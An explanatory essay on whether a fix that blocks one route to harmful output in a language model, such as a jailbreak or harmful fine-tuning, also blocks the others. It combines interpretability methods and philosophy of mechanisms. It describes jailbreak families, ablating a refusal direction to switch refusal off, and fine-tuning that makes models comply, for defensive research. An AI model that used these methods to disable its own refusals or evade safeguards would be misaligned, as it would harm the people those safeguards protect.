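# Whether fixing one route to a harmful behaviour in an AI model also blocks the others

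## What does it mean to fix one route and leave another open?

Large language models sometimes produce output that their developers want to rule out, such as working instructions for a weapon. This harmful behaviour can come about in several ways. A user may disguise the request, or write it in a language that the safety training barely covered. Someone with access to the model may retrain it on harmful examples, after which a plain request is enough. Each of these is a route to the same behaviour. An observer can tell the routes apart from the input or the training history, without knowing anything about the model's internals.

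Developers respond with fixes, and they mostly build a fix on routes they have already seen. What happens on the other routes then varies. Sometimes harmful output falls there too, in which case the fix transfers; sometimes the other routes work as well as before. A natural guess is that this depends on the inside of the model. If two routes pass through one internal state on the way to the harmful output, a change to that state should affect both. If they only look alike from outside, it may not. (When two internal processes count as one is a philosophical question in its own right.)

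### How a chat model learns to refuse

A developer first trains a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The trained model can continue any kind of text, but it has no settled habit of helping with requests or declining them. It learns this habit in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs and the model learns from the ratings (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*).

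Models learn to refuse at the same stages. In the simplest method, developers fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. These pairs show when to refuse but not why, so the model can learn to refuse based on whatever wording the harmful examples share. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trace overrefusal to learned cues that are harmless phrases, which lead the model to refuse harmless requests containing them. The model would presumably also make the opposite error and comply with harmful requests that lack the cues.

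OpenAI's researchers ran into that second error. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, asked the company's o3 model the same technical question in two wordings. It answered the neutral version in full and refused the one that hinted at bad intent. For GPT-5, they changed the training reward to the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1, so an unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. In a controlled comparison, this made answers safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and left safety about the same on openly malicious ones. A reward based on the output can penalise a harmful answer whichever route led to it, so there is reason to hope that it will block more routes than a reward based on how the request looks, though the model still trains only on the prompts in its training set.

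### Jailbreaks, retraining and the places to intervene

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes the attacker as transforming a harmful prompt that the model refuses into another prompt. A judge (a person, or more often a second model) then compares the response with the original prompt, because the new prompt could hide the harmful purpose from the judge too.

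Xu and colleagues sort jailbreaks into seven attack families. Some search for effective strings using the model's own output probabilities or gradients, some scramble the text, and some use another language model to rewrite the prompt. Others build up over many turns of conversation, exploit a specific weakness such as poor coverage of a language, borrow human persuasion techniques, or mutate stock templates. The survey defines each family by its "underlying mechanism", which mostly means how the attacker produced the prompt. Attacks from different families could therefore exploit the same internal weakness, while those within one family could exploit several. Xu and colleagues warn that attacks with similar success rates may need very different defences.

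Defences can also be grouped by where they act. A developer can filter the input, add safety instructions to the system prompt (the standing text placed ahead of the conversation), fine-tune the model, intervene while it generates, or filter the output. The most common way to fine-tune against attacks is adversarial training, in which developers construct attacks and train the model to handle them properly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the result as a game of "cat and mouse", because developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it. Other fixes edit the model's internal representations, for instance to suppress a concept. Developers can also change the environment of a model that acts as an agent. For example, running it in a sandbox that cannot post to the internet prevents some harms, whatever led the model to attempt them.

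Where a fix is applied limits which routes it can block. An input filter that looks for strange encodings won't flag a fluent, persuasive request. An output filter checks the model's answer whichever route produced it, though it too can miss an answer in an unfamiliar form.

### Activations, directions and two formulas

To tell whether two routes meet inside a model, researchers need to be able to inspect and change its internal computation. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list layer by layer. The list for one token at one layer is a vector, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many researchers suspect that models encode concepts as directions in that space.

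There is a simple way to look for such a direction. Run the model on a set of harmful requests and average the activations at a chosen layer and token. Do the same for harmless requests, and subtract:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed difference-in-means directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, one for each layer and each token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. These directions may reflect differences in topic or style as well as in harmfulness, so they tested the candidates on held-out instructions and kept the one that best controlled refusal while changing little else.

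Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, or subtracting it. Ablation means taking something out altogether. To ablate a direction, first rescale r to length 1, then remove from each activation x the part that lies along it:

x′ = x − (x·r)r

Here x·r is the dot product, which measures how far x extends along r. In two dimensions, suppose the harmful mean is (5, 6) and the harmless mean is (2, 2). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction r is (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (4, 7) extends 8 units along r, because 4 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.8 = 8. Removing this component, (4.8, 6.4), leaves (−0.8, 0.6), which has no component along r. The subtraction doesn't change anything the activation encoded at right angles to r. Arditi and colleagues used both operations to switch refusal off and on in 13 open models, though researchers dispute how much of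 refusal one direction accounts for.

Interference matters because a property that can be read off a model's activations may not control its behaviour. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that three code-writing models complied with most harmful requests after fine-tuning on 300 harmful instructions with compliant answers. Yet probes, simple classifiers trained on activations, could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Their AUC (the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one) stayed above 0.97 in the late layers. The information was still in the activations but no longer reliably led to a refusal. Each version of the model got its own new probe, so the result does not show that the original safety mechanism survived intact.

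Activation patching is more selective than zeroing an activation. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a second prompt and overwrites one activation with the saved value. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in". If copying an activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run moves the answer towards "Paris", that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Zeroing the same activation would also have removed anything else it held, such as the information that the sentence is in English.

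Copying an activation from a normal run into a disrupted one tests whether it is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, while copying from the disrupted run into the normal one tests whether it is *necessary*. A component can matter even if restoring it alone leaves the output unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a circuit that needs two components together, so restoring only one does nothing. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, therefore concludes too much when it takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information lay elsewhere.

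### Two routes and two fixes

Researchers usually measure how open a route is by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack.

Suppose a model has two routes to the same harmful behaviour, and route A succeeds 60% of the time and route B 40%. Each route begins with its own processing, then passes through a shared stage that every harmful answer depends on. One developer weakens the shared stage, which cuts A's success rate to 15% and B's to 10%. Another developer studies only route A and changes something before the two routes meet, which cuts A's success rate to 5% but leaves B's at 40%.

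| | Route A | Route B | Average | Better route for an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 60% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Fix on the shared stage | 15% | 10% | 12.5% | 15% |
| Fix upstream on A alone | 5% | 40% | 22.5% | 40% |

The upstream fix is the better of the two on route A. Xu and colleagues define the defence success rate as the relative fall in attack success. By that measure, the upstream fix scores 92% on route A and 55% when attack success is averaged over both routes. Against an adversary who switches to route B, attack success falls from 60% to 40%, a relative fall of a third. The fix scores zero on route B alone, which shows no transfer.

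The average also depends on the mix of tests. If nine prompts in ten come from route A, the upstream fix appears to cut harmful answers from 58% to 8.5%, but an adversary who uses the open route still gets them 40% of the time.

A more capable adversary picks a route separately for each request. Its success rate depends on how often A and B succeed on the same requests, which cannot be determined from their individual rates. Before any fix, the adversary succeeds on 60% of requests if B works only where A also works, and on 100% if the two work on entirely different requests. After the upstream fix, the range is 40% to 45%. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general method, which is to take the most damaging attack for each input and then average over inputs. The result is never lower than the score of the best single attack, provided the adversary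 has all the single attacks available.

None of these figures shows whether a fix has made the model less useful. A model that refuses everything scores zero on both routes, which would look like perfect transfer. A fall on route B is therefore weak evidence of transfer until someone has checked that the model still answers harmless requests.

### Average and worst case

The relevant column of the table depends on who is using the model. Ordinary users who come across a harmful answer take routes by chance or habit, so the average success rate, weighted by how often they take each route, estimates how often they get harmful answers. Someone who wants a harmful answer will look for the route that works, so the maximum is the right figure in that case.

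Research on image classifiers drew this distinction before chat models existed. Tramèr and Boneh, in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), noted that a classifier's average error over several kinds of image distortion best shows the trade-offs between them, but is not the most appropriate measure for security. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) matches the average to an attacker who picks a type of distortion at random, and the maximum to an attacker who picks the most effective type.

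According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, monitoring and filtering prevent many unintentional harms but remain imperfect against attacks optimised to defeat them, and progress on worst-case robustness has been slow. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that success rates on recent systems can vary widely between types of attack. Campaigns of 50,000 attempts that relied on disguising the text succeeded at most 0.2% of the time on two of Anthropic's Claude models. Adaptive attacks, which revise the prompt in response to the model's replies, succeeded far more often, mostly by changing how a request was framed. An average over the two types would mainly reflect how many attempts of each the testers ran.

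Repeated tries raise a similar problem within a single route. If an attack has a 30% chance of success on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 97%, while the chance of ten successes is about six in a million. *The Great Pretender* (2026) separates these two ways of counting. The first suits an attacker who needs only one success, and the second measures how consistent an attack is. A reported success rate may use either. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions about which system is safer come from comparing unlike quantities. A claim that a fix transfers from route A to route B should likewise rest on tests that use the same requests, number of tries and judge on each route, before and after the fix.

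### Transfer between routes and transfer between models

The literature on jailbreaks usually uses "transfer" in a different sense, to mean that an attack found on one model also works on another. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this on 20 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), with 33 jailbreak strategies applied to 313 harmful requests. Transfer was more likely when the jailbreak worked more strongly on the first model, and also when the two models represented harmless prompts more similarly, measured by which prompts were near neighbours in each model. When the researchers made one model more similar to another by training it on the other's answers to harmless prompts, more jailbreaks transferred, which suggests that similarity is a cause of transfer and not just a correlate.

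Those experiments test the same attack on different models. The question about fixes concerns different routes in one model, with and without the fix, and its answer can differ from theirs. Routes A and B might each work on every model yet share nothing inside any of them, or they might share a stage that exists in only one model.

The second possibility is a practical one because the way a developer trains refusal seems to affect how the model computes it. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three training methods on three models of different design. Training on written reasoning that justifies each safety decision produced a distinct kind of refusal computation in all three models. A shared stage found in one model may be missing from another that learned to refuse the same requests by a different method.

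## When do two routes count as the same causal process?

Suppose a persuasive prompt and an encoded prompt both lead a model to write the same harmful instructions. Whether the two routes run through the same causal process depends on what the model computes between prompt and output, and on how similar two computations must be to count as the same process. Philosophers of science have debated similar questions for decades, mostly about minds, minerals and diseases.

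### One name, two materials

Humans and octopuses can presumably both feel pain, though their nervous systems differ greatly. Philosophers call a state *multiply realisable* if different physical states, called its realisers, can each play its role. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam used this idea to argue against the theory that every type of mental state is identical to a type of brain state.

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, built a more general argument on it. His example is Gresham's law, usually stated as "bad money drives out good". People exchange money by handing over strings of wampum or dollar bills, or by signing cheques. A physical description that covered every such exchange would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unlike things joined by "or". An economist doesn't need that description. If Gresham's law is true, it is true of monetary exchanges whatever their physical form,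 and the lack of a common physical description doesn't weaken the evidence for it.

A jailbreak seems to be the same sort of category, because researchers define it by its effect on the model's answer, whatever internal process produces that effect. On Fodor's view, they could still discover true generalisations about jailbreaks, perhaps including which fixes stop them, without first finding anything inside the model that all jailbreaks share.

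Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, thought this kind of reasoning too hasty. He uses the example of jade, which people once took for a single mineral but is in fact two, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose millions of jade samples have all been green, but the records show that every one was jadeite. Each sample is a positive instance of the generalisation "jade is green", but none is evidence about nephrite. The generalisation therefore lacks *projectibility*, which means that its observed instances give reason to expect the next one to fit too. "Jadeite is green" is projectible, but "jade is green" combines that well-supported claim with a claim about nephrite that has no evidence behind it.

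Kim also explains what would go wrong if "jade is green" did pass. Suppose observations confirm that all Fs are G. The same observations are positive instances of "everything that is F or H is G", whatever H is. If they confirmed that wider claim, they would also confirm its consequence that all Hs are G, even if no one had ever observed an H.

A developer can wrongly conclude that a fix stops jailbreaks in general when she has tested it on only one kind. Suppose it stops 990 of the 1,000 jailbreaks she tries, but all 1,000 turn out to have been persuasive prompts. She still doesn't know whether it stops encoded prompts, and testing another 10,000 persuasive prompts wouldn't help her find out.

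A category that divides in two can still support generalisations. Kim notes that emeralds divide into African and non-African ones, yet an African emerald is good evidence about the rest because we believe the two groups are alike in the relevant way. So his argument counts against "jailbreak" as a category only if the routes it covers differ inside the model in ways that matter to the fix. Kim mostly compares species, but he allows that a single system may use alternative mechanisms for one function, which is the case relevant to two routes in one model.

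Jailbreaks share an effect by definition, but whether they share anything else is an empirical question. "Jailbreak" may be a name like "jade", which covers two different minerals. A possible comparison from medicine is "fever of unknown origin", a label discussed in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (de Canson, 2026) that groups patients who share only a symptom.

The answer may also depend on the fix. If an output filter works on one route, that is some evidence that it will work on another, as long as the two routes produce similar answers, so Fodor's optimism suits this kind of fix. Kim's caution suits an edit to one internal direction, because perhaps only some routes use that direction.

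### Where a mechanism begins and ends

Kim sorts processes by their causal powers, so things belong to one kind insofar as they can bring about similar effects. Applying this to a chain of computation requires an account of what the chain consists of. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. When one neuron signals to another, the entities include neurons, transmitter molecules and receptors, and the activities include the release, diffusion and binding of the transmitter. A complete description of a mechanism leaves no gap between one stage and the next. In a language model, the entities would be activations and components such as attention heads (units that move information between tokens), and the activities would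 be the operations these components perform.

Machamer and colleagues identify a mechanism by its entities and activities, its start and finish conditions, and its functional role. By that standard the persuasive prompt and the encoded prompt set off two different mechanisms, simply because their start conditions differ. But the standard also applies to parts of a chain. Suppose the routes run like this:

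Route A: a₁ → a₂ → s → harmful answer

Route B: b₁ → s → harmful answer

The two routes differ as whole chains, but they are the same from stage s onwards. That shared stretch has its own start and finish, and it is what matters for predicting whether a fix for one route transfers to the other.

Carl Craver, who co-wrote that definition, later argued in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009) that convention always plays some part in deciding where one mechanism ends and another begins, and when two mechanisms are of the same type. He was criticising Richard Boyd's theory of natural kinds, the groupings that exist in nature whether or not people recognise them. On the usual reading of that theory, a natural kind is a cluster of properties that a shared mechanism holds together. People's purposes would then help to determine what the kind is if they help to determine what the mechanism is.

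In *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, Onishi and Serpico (2021) find three problems in Craver's argument, each with a counterpart in language models. One is that the boundary of a mechanism is unclear. The system prompt, for example, could count as part of the process that produces a harmful answer or as background. Another is that the right degree of abstraction is unclear. If a researcher records every activation, no two prompts produce the same process, but many do if she records only that the model treats the request as harmless and then complies.

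Causal histories and mechanisms don't correspond one to one. In HIV infection, different histories lead to the same mechanism and the same set of symptoms. In tertiary syphilis, one history leads to different mechanisms in different circumstances. Someone trying to prevent HIV infection has reason to separate cases by how people caught the virus, while a doctor choosing drugs has reason to group them. Routes A and B, which meet at s, have the same structure as the HIV case. A developer who wants to screen prompts should separate them, while one who wants to change s should treat them as one process.

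Realists think this gives purposes too much weight. De Canson thinks two cases of coronary heart disease resemble each other in ways nobody imposed on them. She argues that if diseases are natural kinds, an underlying mechanism explains why a disease's symptoms, test results, prognosis and response to treatment go together. Two patients have the same disease if the same mechanism is at work in both, even if no one has identified it yet. Their histories don't determine whether they have the same disease, since smoking can cause lung cancer in one person and heart disease in another.

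One attraction of this view is that it allows a grouping to be wrong. Biomedical researchers who find a cluster of symptoms look for a mechanism behind it, and they sometimes discover that they had drawn the category wrongly. If they were free to choose the grouping, it is hard to see what they would be wrong about. Similarly, two researchers who disagree about whether persuasive and encoded prompts meet at s seem to disagree about the model, not just about how to use a word.

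Defenders of interest-relativity can accept that experiments have definite results. They argue that someone first has to choose the behaviour, the components and the level of detail, and that several choices may describe the model equally faithfully. A looser notion of mechanism does not obviously remove the choice. Muhammad Ali Khalidi proposed that natural kinds are highly connected nodes in causal networks, but Onishi and Serpico argue that purposes play a role in this account too.

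One could also drop causes from the account. Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, objects to the theory's reliance on mechanisms and instead uses how stably properties cluster. Here, that would mean grouping routes that the same fixes have tended to stop, without asking why. Onishi and Serpico reply that some scientific inferences can't be reconstructed without considering the underlying process. Jade helps to show why, because the name covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A generalisation about jade might have held in every test only because every sample was jadeite.

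The dispute matters less for fixes than for natural kinds in general, because developers group routes for a clear purpose, which is to learn which ones a fix will stop. Once they have specified the behaviour, the routes and the interventions, whether a given intervention stops both routes is a fact about the model. A developer who can edit activations may still group routes differently from one who can only filter prompts, and both groupings may be right.

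### What follows when a fix stops one route and not the other

When a fix stops route A but leaves route B open, one might infer that the two are different processes. Neuroscientists often make this kind of inference. The patient known as H.M. had surgery that removed his hippocampus on both sides. Afterwards he could learn new skills but could not retain new facts or events. Researchers concluded that these two kinds of memory, which had been grouped under one term, depend on distinct mechanisms.

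Craver (2004), in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, does not dispute that conclusion but denies that the inference works in general. Either of a person's kidneys can fail without the other, but they are two mechanisms of the same kind. A model could likewise contain two copies of one computation in different places, with A using one copy and B the other. Editing A's copy would leave B's unchanged, but training that discourages that type of computation wherever it occurs might weaken both. So "the same process" can mean the same components or the same type of computation, and different fixes target each.

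Two routes can fail separately and still share components. Craver cites David Plaut (1995), who argued that damage to a single neural network can disrupt two of its abilities independently. In the simpler case of the two chains above, a fix on a₂ stops A but not B, although both pass through s. When a fix on one route doesn't block another, this shows that the fix missed whatever the routes share, if anything.

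### Which differences matter

Any two processes differ in some respect, so we need a principle for deciding which differences to ignore. Lawrence Shapiro's *Multiple Realizations* (2000) proposes that two things realise a function in different ways only if they differ in the properties by which they perform it. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design count as the same realisation, because the metal makes no difference to how they pull a cork. A waiter's corkscrew, which levers against the rim of the bottle, is a different realisation from a winged corkscrew, which uses two arms. Shapiro concluded that multiple realisation is much rarer than philosophers had assumed.

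The test gives plausible results when applied to a model. Two routes that reach s through different attention heads count as the same process if the heads compute the same quantity in the same way, like steel and aluminium corkscrews of the same design. Two routes count as different processes if one makes the model represent a harmful request as harmless, while the other leaves the request represented as harmful but blocks the step from that representation to a refusal. A fix that helps the model to recognise harmful requests would address only the first.

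Rosenberg (2001) objects that natural selection, the source of multiple realisation in nature, itself produces differences that matter. Selection favours an effect whatever structure produces it, so it can preserve quite different structures with the same function. Training on outputs is similar in this one respect, since it can reinforce any computation that makes a refusal more likely. This is a reason to take seriously the possibility of several processes in a model, but it does not show how common they are.

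To apply Shapiro's test, a researcher must already know which properties are causally relevant. James Woodward's interventionist theory of causation (*Making Things Happen*, 2003) suggests a way to find out. Roughly, X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention is a change to X that affects Y only through X. Activation patching is meant to approximate such an intervention, but it falls short when the copied activation also carries other information that affects the answer.

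Woodward also distinguishes causal relations by their stability, meaning how widely they continue to hold when background conditions change. If setting s to its value from a refused run stops route A in every language and for prompts of any length, that relation is more stable than one that holds for a single prompt template. An unstable relation may be really causal, but it is a poor basis for a fix that has to work on untested prompts.

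A cause can be described more or less finely. In *Mental Causation* (1992), Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that pecks at anything red and so pecks at a scarlet triangle. Scarlet was enough to produce the peck but wasn't necessary, because the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson. "Coloured" is too broad, because the pigeon would have ignored green. "Red" includes everything the effect required and nothing more. Yablo called such a cause *proportional* to its effect.

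The exact list of activations that one prompt produces is too specific, like "scarlet". If researchers described processes in that much detail, every prompt would have its own, and they could never explain why a fix on one prompt also stopped another. "The final layer is active" is too general, like "coloured". This is true of every route and every harmless answer, so all routes would share a process, and researchers could not use that to predict which fixes transfer. A better candidate might be "the signal that normally triggers refusal is weak". It would be proportional if the model complied whenever that signal was weak, for whatever reason, and refused again once the signal was restored.

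### Causes with a backup

A simple test for a cause is to ask whether the effect would have happened without it. The test gives the wrong answer when there is a backup. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and Suzy's stone arrives first and breaks it. Her throw caused the bottle to break, but it fails the test because Billy's stone would have broken the bottle a moment later. Philosophers call this *preemption*. If both stones strike at once, each hard enough to break the bottle alone, the case is one of *overdetermination*, and neither throw passes the test.

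The same problem can arise inside a model. Suppose the model has two internal states, P and Q, and gives a harmful answer if either is on. Route A switches on both, and route B switches on only Q.

| Intervention | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| None | harmful answer | harmful answer |
| Switch P off | harmful answer | harmful answer |
| Switch Q off | harmful answer | no harmful answer |
| Switch both off | no harmful answer | no harmful answer |

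Route A still works if only P or only Q is switched off. A researcher who relied on the simple test would conclude that neither state contributes to A, and so that A and B have nothing in common. The usual remedy is to test one state while holding the other fixed. With P already off, switching Q off stops route A, so Q does contribute to it.

Preemption is harder to spot. Suppose instead that on route A the state P becomes active first and keeps Q inactive unless something disables P. A recording of an ordinary run would then show no trace of Q on route A. Once a developer disables P, Q takes over, and A now depends on Q, as B does. A fix can therefore give two routes a shared state when they had none before. Researchers have found backup components of roughly this kind in real models.

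### A working criterion

Together these points suggest a criterion that is modest enough to use:

*Two routes share a process, relative to a stated set of interventions, when those interventions disable both routes by acting on a state that lies on both.*

A state lies on a route if the route changes that state and the change helps produce the harmful behaviour. To check whether the change helps, a researcher may have to keep backup mechanisms inactive, as with P and Q. The state should also be proportional to the behaviour, which rules out trivial candidates such as the activity of the final layer.

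The phrase "by acting on a state that lies on both" excludes another kind of false positive. Heavy random noise in every layer would disable both routes even if they had no particular state in common, because the model could no longer write a coherent sentence. An intervention on s that stops harmful answers and leaves harmless answers almost unchanged is much better evidence that s is a shared stage.

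Whether two routes count as the same causal process can depend on the set of interventions considered, so that set has to be explicit. When P and Q are both on, switching Q off disables only route B, so A and B do not share a process relative to that intervention. If P is already off, switching Q off disables both routes, so they do share one. Developers need to know this difference because a fix on Q will transfer to route A only if P is off.

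Real interventions will rarely disable a route completely, so they measure how far two routes share a process. Suppose, as before, that an intervention on the shared stage cuts harmful answers by three quarters on both routes. The remaining quarter might come from other paths, or the intervention might have changed that stage too little. If harmful answers had fallen by only a fifth on route B, reporting only that the routes share a process would be misleading. The size of the fall on each route is more informative.

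A realist about mechanisms can accept this criterion even though people choose the set of interventions. The set can include interventions that nobody yet knows how to perform, so two routes may share a process that no current tool would reveal. Someone who thinks that mechanisms are partly conventional can accept the same criterion and point out that no particular set is privileged. The two can agree about which fixes will transfer while disagreeing about whether nature contains one correct list of processes.

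### Is the criterion circular?

If sharing a process just means that the same intervention stops both routes, then citing a shared process doesn't seem to explain why a fix for one route also stops the other. It only restates that the fix stops both.

Fodor faced a similar difficulty. He wanted to define natural kinds as the categories that appear in scientific laws, but admitted that "law" was just as unclear and that he didn't know how to avoid the circularity. Kim argued that if a mixed category can't appear in laws because it isn't a kind, and the reason it isn't a kind is that it can't appear in laws, then nobody has explained what is wrong with it. De Canson's account of disease may also be circular. A mechanism is supposed to explain how patients respond to treatment, so a doctor who had grouped patients only by their response could not then use the grouping to explain it.

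To predict whether a fix for one route will also block another, researchers need to use interventions other than that fix to establish that the routes share a process. A doctor who finds the same bacterium in two patients with different symptoms can explain why one antibiotic cured both, because she identified the bacterium without using the antibiotic.

Suppose researchers use activation patching to show that routes A and B in a model both depend on s. A developer then fine-tunes the model on examples from route A. The researchers check, using only route A, that the fine-tuning has changed s in the way that patching showed would block the behaviour. They predict that route B will also produce fewer harmful answers, and only then test it.

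The check on route A is essential because a shared stage doesn't help if the fix acts on a₂, before the routes meet. With the check in place, the explanation makes a claim that could turn out to be false. Harmful answers might continue on route B because a backup became active there, or because fine-tuning changed s only on prompts that resemble the training examples. The researchers would learn something from either failure, which they couldn't if "shared process" were only another name for transfer.

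This answers the charge of circularity but leaves open how different the interventions have to be. Ablating a direction and then predicting that steering against it will work is a weak test, because the two operations change nearly the same thing. Predicting the effect of fine-tuning from activation patching is a stronger one. Craver remarks that some of the best evidence for a kind of entity comes from detecting and manipulating it with independent techniques. The same seems true of a shared stage, though independence is a matter of degree and nobody has a precise measure of it.

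Fixes that retrain the model raise a further problem, because researchers establish the role of s before training, but the developer cares about the model afterwards. Training may strengthen a backup or give s a different role. Ideally, the relation between s and the behaviour would be stable in Woodward's sense and survive the change, but a test on the old model can't guarantee this.

The criterion also does not remove the worry about jade. Researchers test samples of persuasive prompts and encoded prompts, but "persuasive prompt" may itself cover two different things, as "jade" covers two minerals. They could divide the category and test each part, then divide again, and logic does not determine where to stop. They stop when they have evidence that a further division would matter no more than dividing emeralds into African and other emeralds.

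Proportionality doesn't settle how detailed a description should be either. If the pigeon's trainer had only shown it scarlet and green, she could not tell whether it pecks at red or only at scarlet. Similarly, the right description of s depends on which alternatives the researchers have tried. A coarser description covers more routes but leads to more mistaken predictions. A sensible policy would be to use the coarsest description whose predictions about new fixes are still right often enough. How often is enough depends on the harm, and a developer worried about weapon instructions should accept fewer mistakes than one worried about rude replies.

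## How can one test whether two routes share a process inside a model?

Researchers have several ways to look for a state that lies on both routes. The easiest tests compare activations, which shows only whether the two routes look alike inside the model. The most informative tests copy a state from one run into another.

### Comparing directions

The simplest test gives each route a direction and measures the angle between the two. For route A, average the activations over successful jailbreak prompts and subtract the average over the same requests asked plainly. Do the same for route B, then calculate the cosine:

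cos(r_A, r_B) = (r_A · r_B) / (|r_A| |r_B|)

A cosine of 1 means the directions point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and each has length 5, so their cosine is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero, so even 0.3 looks large by comparison.

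Part of that 0.3 may come from the method, because both directions are computed by subtracting the same average, the one for plain requests. Suppose the averages for A, B and plain requests are three vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, so they have nothing in common. Subtracting the plain-request average from the other two gives differences with a dot product of 1 and a length of √2 each, so their cosine is 0.5. The differences share a departure from plain requests, which might reflect only that jailbreak prompts are longer. A better baseline for each route is the average over attempts of the same kind that the model refused.

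A low cosine similarity is also hard to interpret, because the routes may use different directions in an early layer and still produce the same state in a later layer.

### Trying a probe on a route it has not seen

A researcher can train a probe to tell successful jailbreaks from refused requests using only routes A and C, then test it on route B. If the probe works on B, the activations there carry some of the same information in the same form. This is better evidence than a cosine similarity because the probe could easily have failed, but it doesn't show that the model uses the information.

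The probe may also have picked up that the model is about to comply, which is true of every successful jailbreak by definition. Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) give a reason to take this possibility seriously in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*. They studied three models that take both images and text, using pairs of inputs that differ in one word or one part of the image. With a photo of a railing at the edge of a drop, for instance, it is safe to ask about standing behind the railing but not beyond it. The models had to classify each combination as safe or unsafe. A linear probe on the last token predicted the model's own verdict better than it predicted the correct label, even where the model was wrong.

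A late-layer probe that works on every route may only be detecting the model's decision to produce the harmful behaviour. All routes share that decision trivially, just as they all use the final layer. A probe that works on every route in an earlier layer, before the decision can be detected, would be better evidence of a shared process.

### Using one route's intervention on another

Steering and ablation test whether the model uses a direction. Researchers derive an intervention from route A, such as subtracting r_A while the model runs, and then apply it to route B.

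Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues did something similar within each of their two sets of pairs. For every pair, they averaged the difference between safe and unsafe inputs over all the other pairs, then added this average direction to the last token's activation. Doing this in later layers shifted the verdict, so the direction was not specific to one example. But they calculated separate directions for word changes and image changes. Testing whether the two kinds of change share a process would require using the word direction on the image pairs and the image direction on the word pairs.

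With several routes, the results fit in a *transfer matrix*. Its entry for an intervention derived from route i and tested on route j is

T(i,j) = 1 − (success of j after the intervention from i) / (success of j before)

A value of 1 means the intervention stopped route j completely, and 0 means it made no difference. A negative value means route j became more successful.

In this invented example, routes A, B and C start with success rates of 60%, 40% and 50%. The table gives their success rates after each intervention, with T in brackets.

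| Intervention derived from | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% (0.90) | 10% (0.75) | 40% (0.20) |
| B | 15% (0.75) | 4% (0.90) | 40% (0.20) |
| C | 54% (0.10) | 36% (0.10) | 10% (0.80) |

Routes A and B seem to share a process, because an intervention derived from either one reduces the other's success rate by three quarters. Route C is barely involved in that process.

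There is a duller explanation, which is that the interventions from A and B make the model more inclined to refuse anything. To check, the researcher needs a generic push towards refusal that owes nothing to any jailbreak. She can compute a direction from plain harmful and plain harmless requests, as Arditi and colleagues did, and add it to the activations. She sets its strength separately for each row, so that the model refuses as many harmless requests as it did under the intervention she is checking. Suppose she gets these success rates:

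| Generic push matched to | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention from A | 15% | 10% | 40% |
| Intervention from B | 15% | 10% | 40% |
| Intervention from C | 54% | 36% | 45% |

She can recalculate the matrix using success after the matched push as the baseline, instead of success before any intervention. The entry for A on A becomes 1 − 6/15 = 0.60, and the entry for A on B becomes 1 − 10/10 = 0.

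| Intervention derived from | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |

The results no longer show a link between A and B. Each intervention still affects its own route more than the generic push does, but it affects the other route no more than that push. Perhaps A and B both leave the model close to refusing, so that a slight push makes it refuse, whereas C leaves it far from refusing.

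A general increase in refusal can be a *shared lever*, meaning that it stops both routes without being part of how either one works, just as a brake can stop a car whether an engine or a slope is moving it. To count as part of a shared route, the internal state that a researcher alters must also be one that both jailbreaks themselves change.

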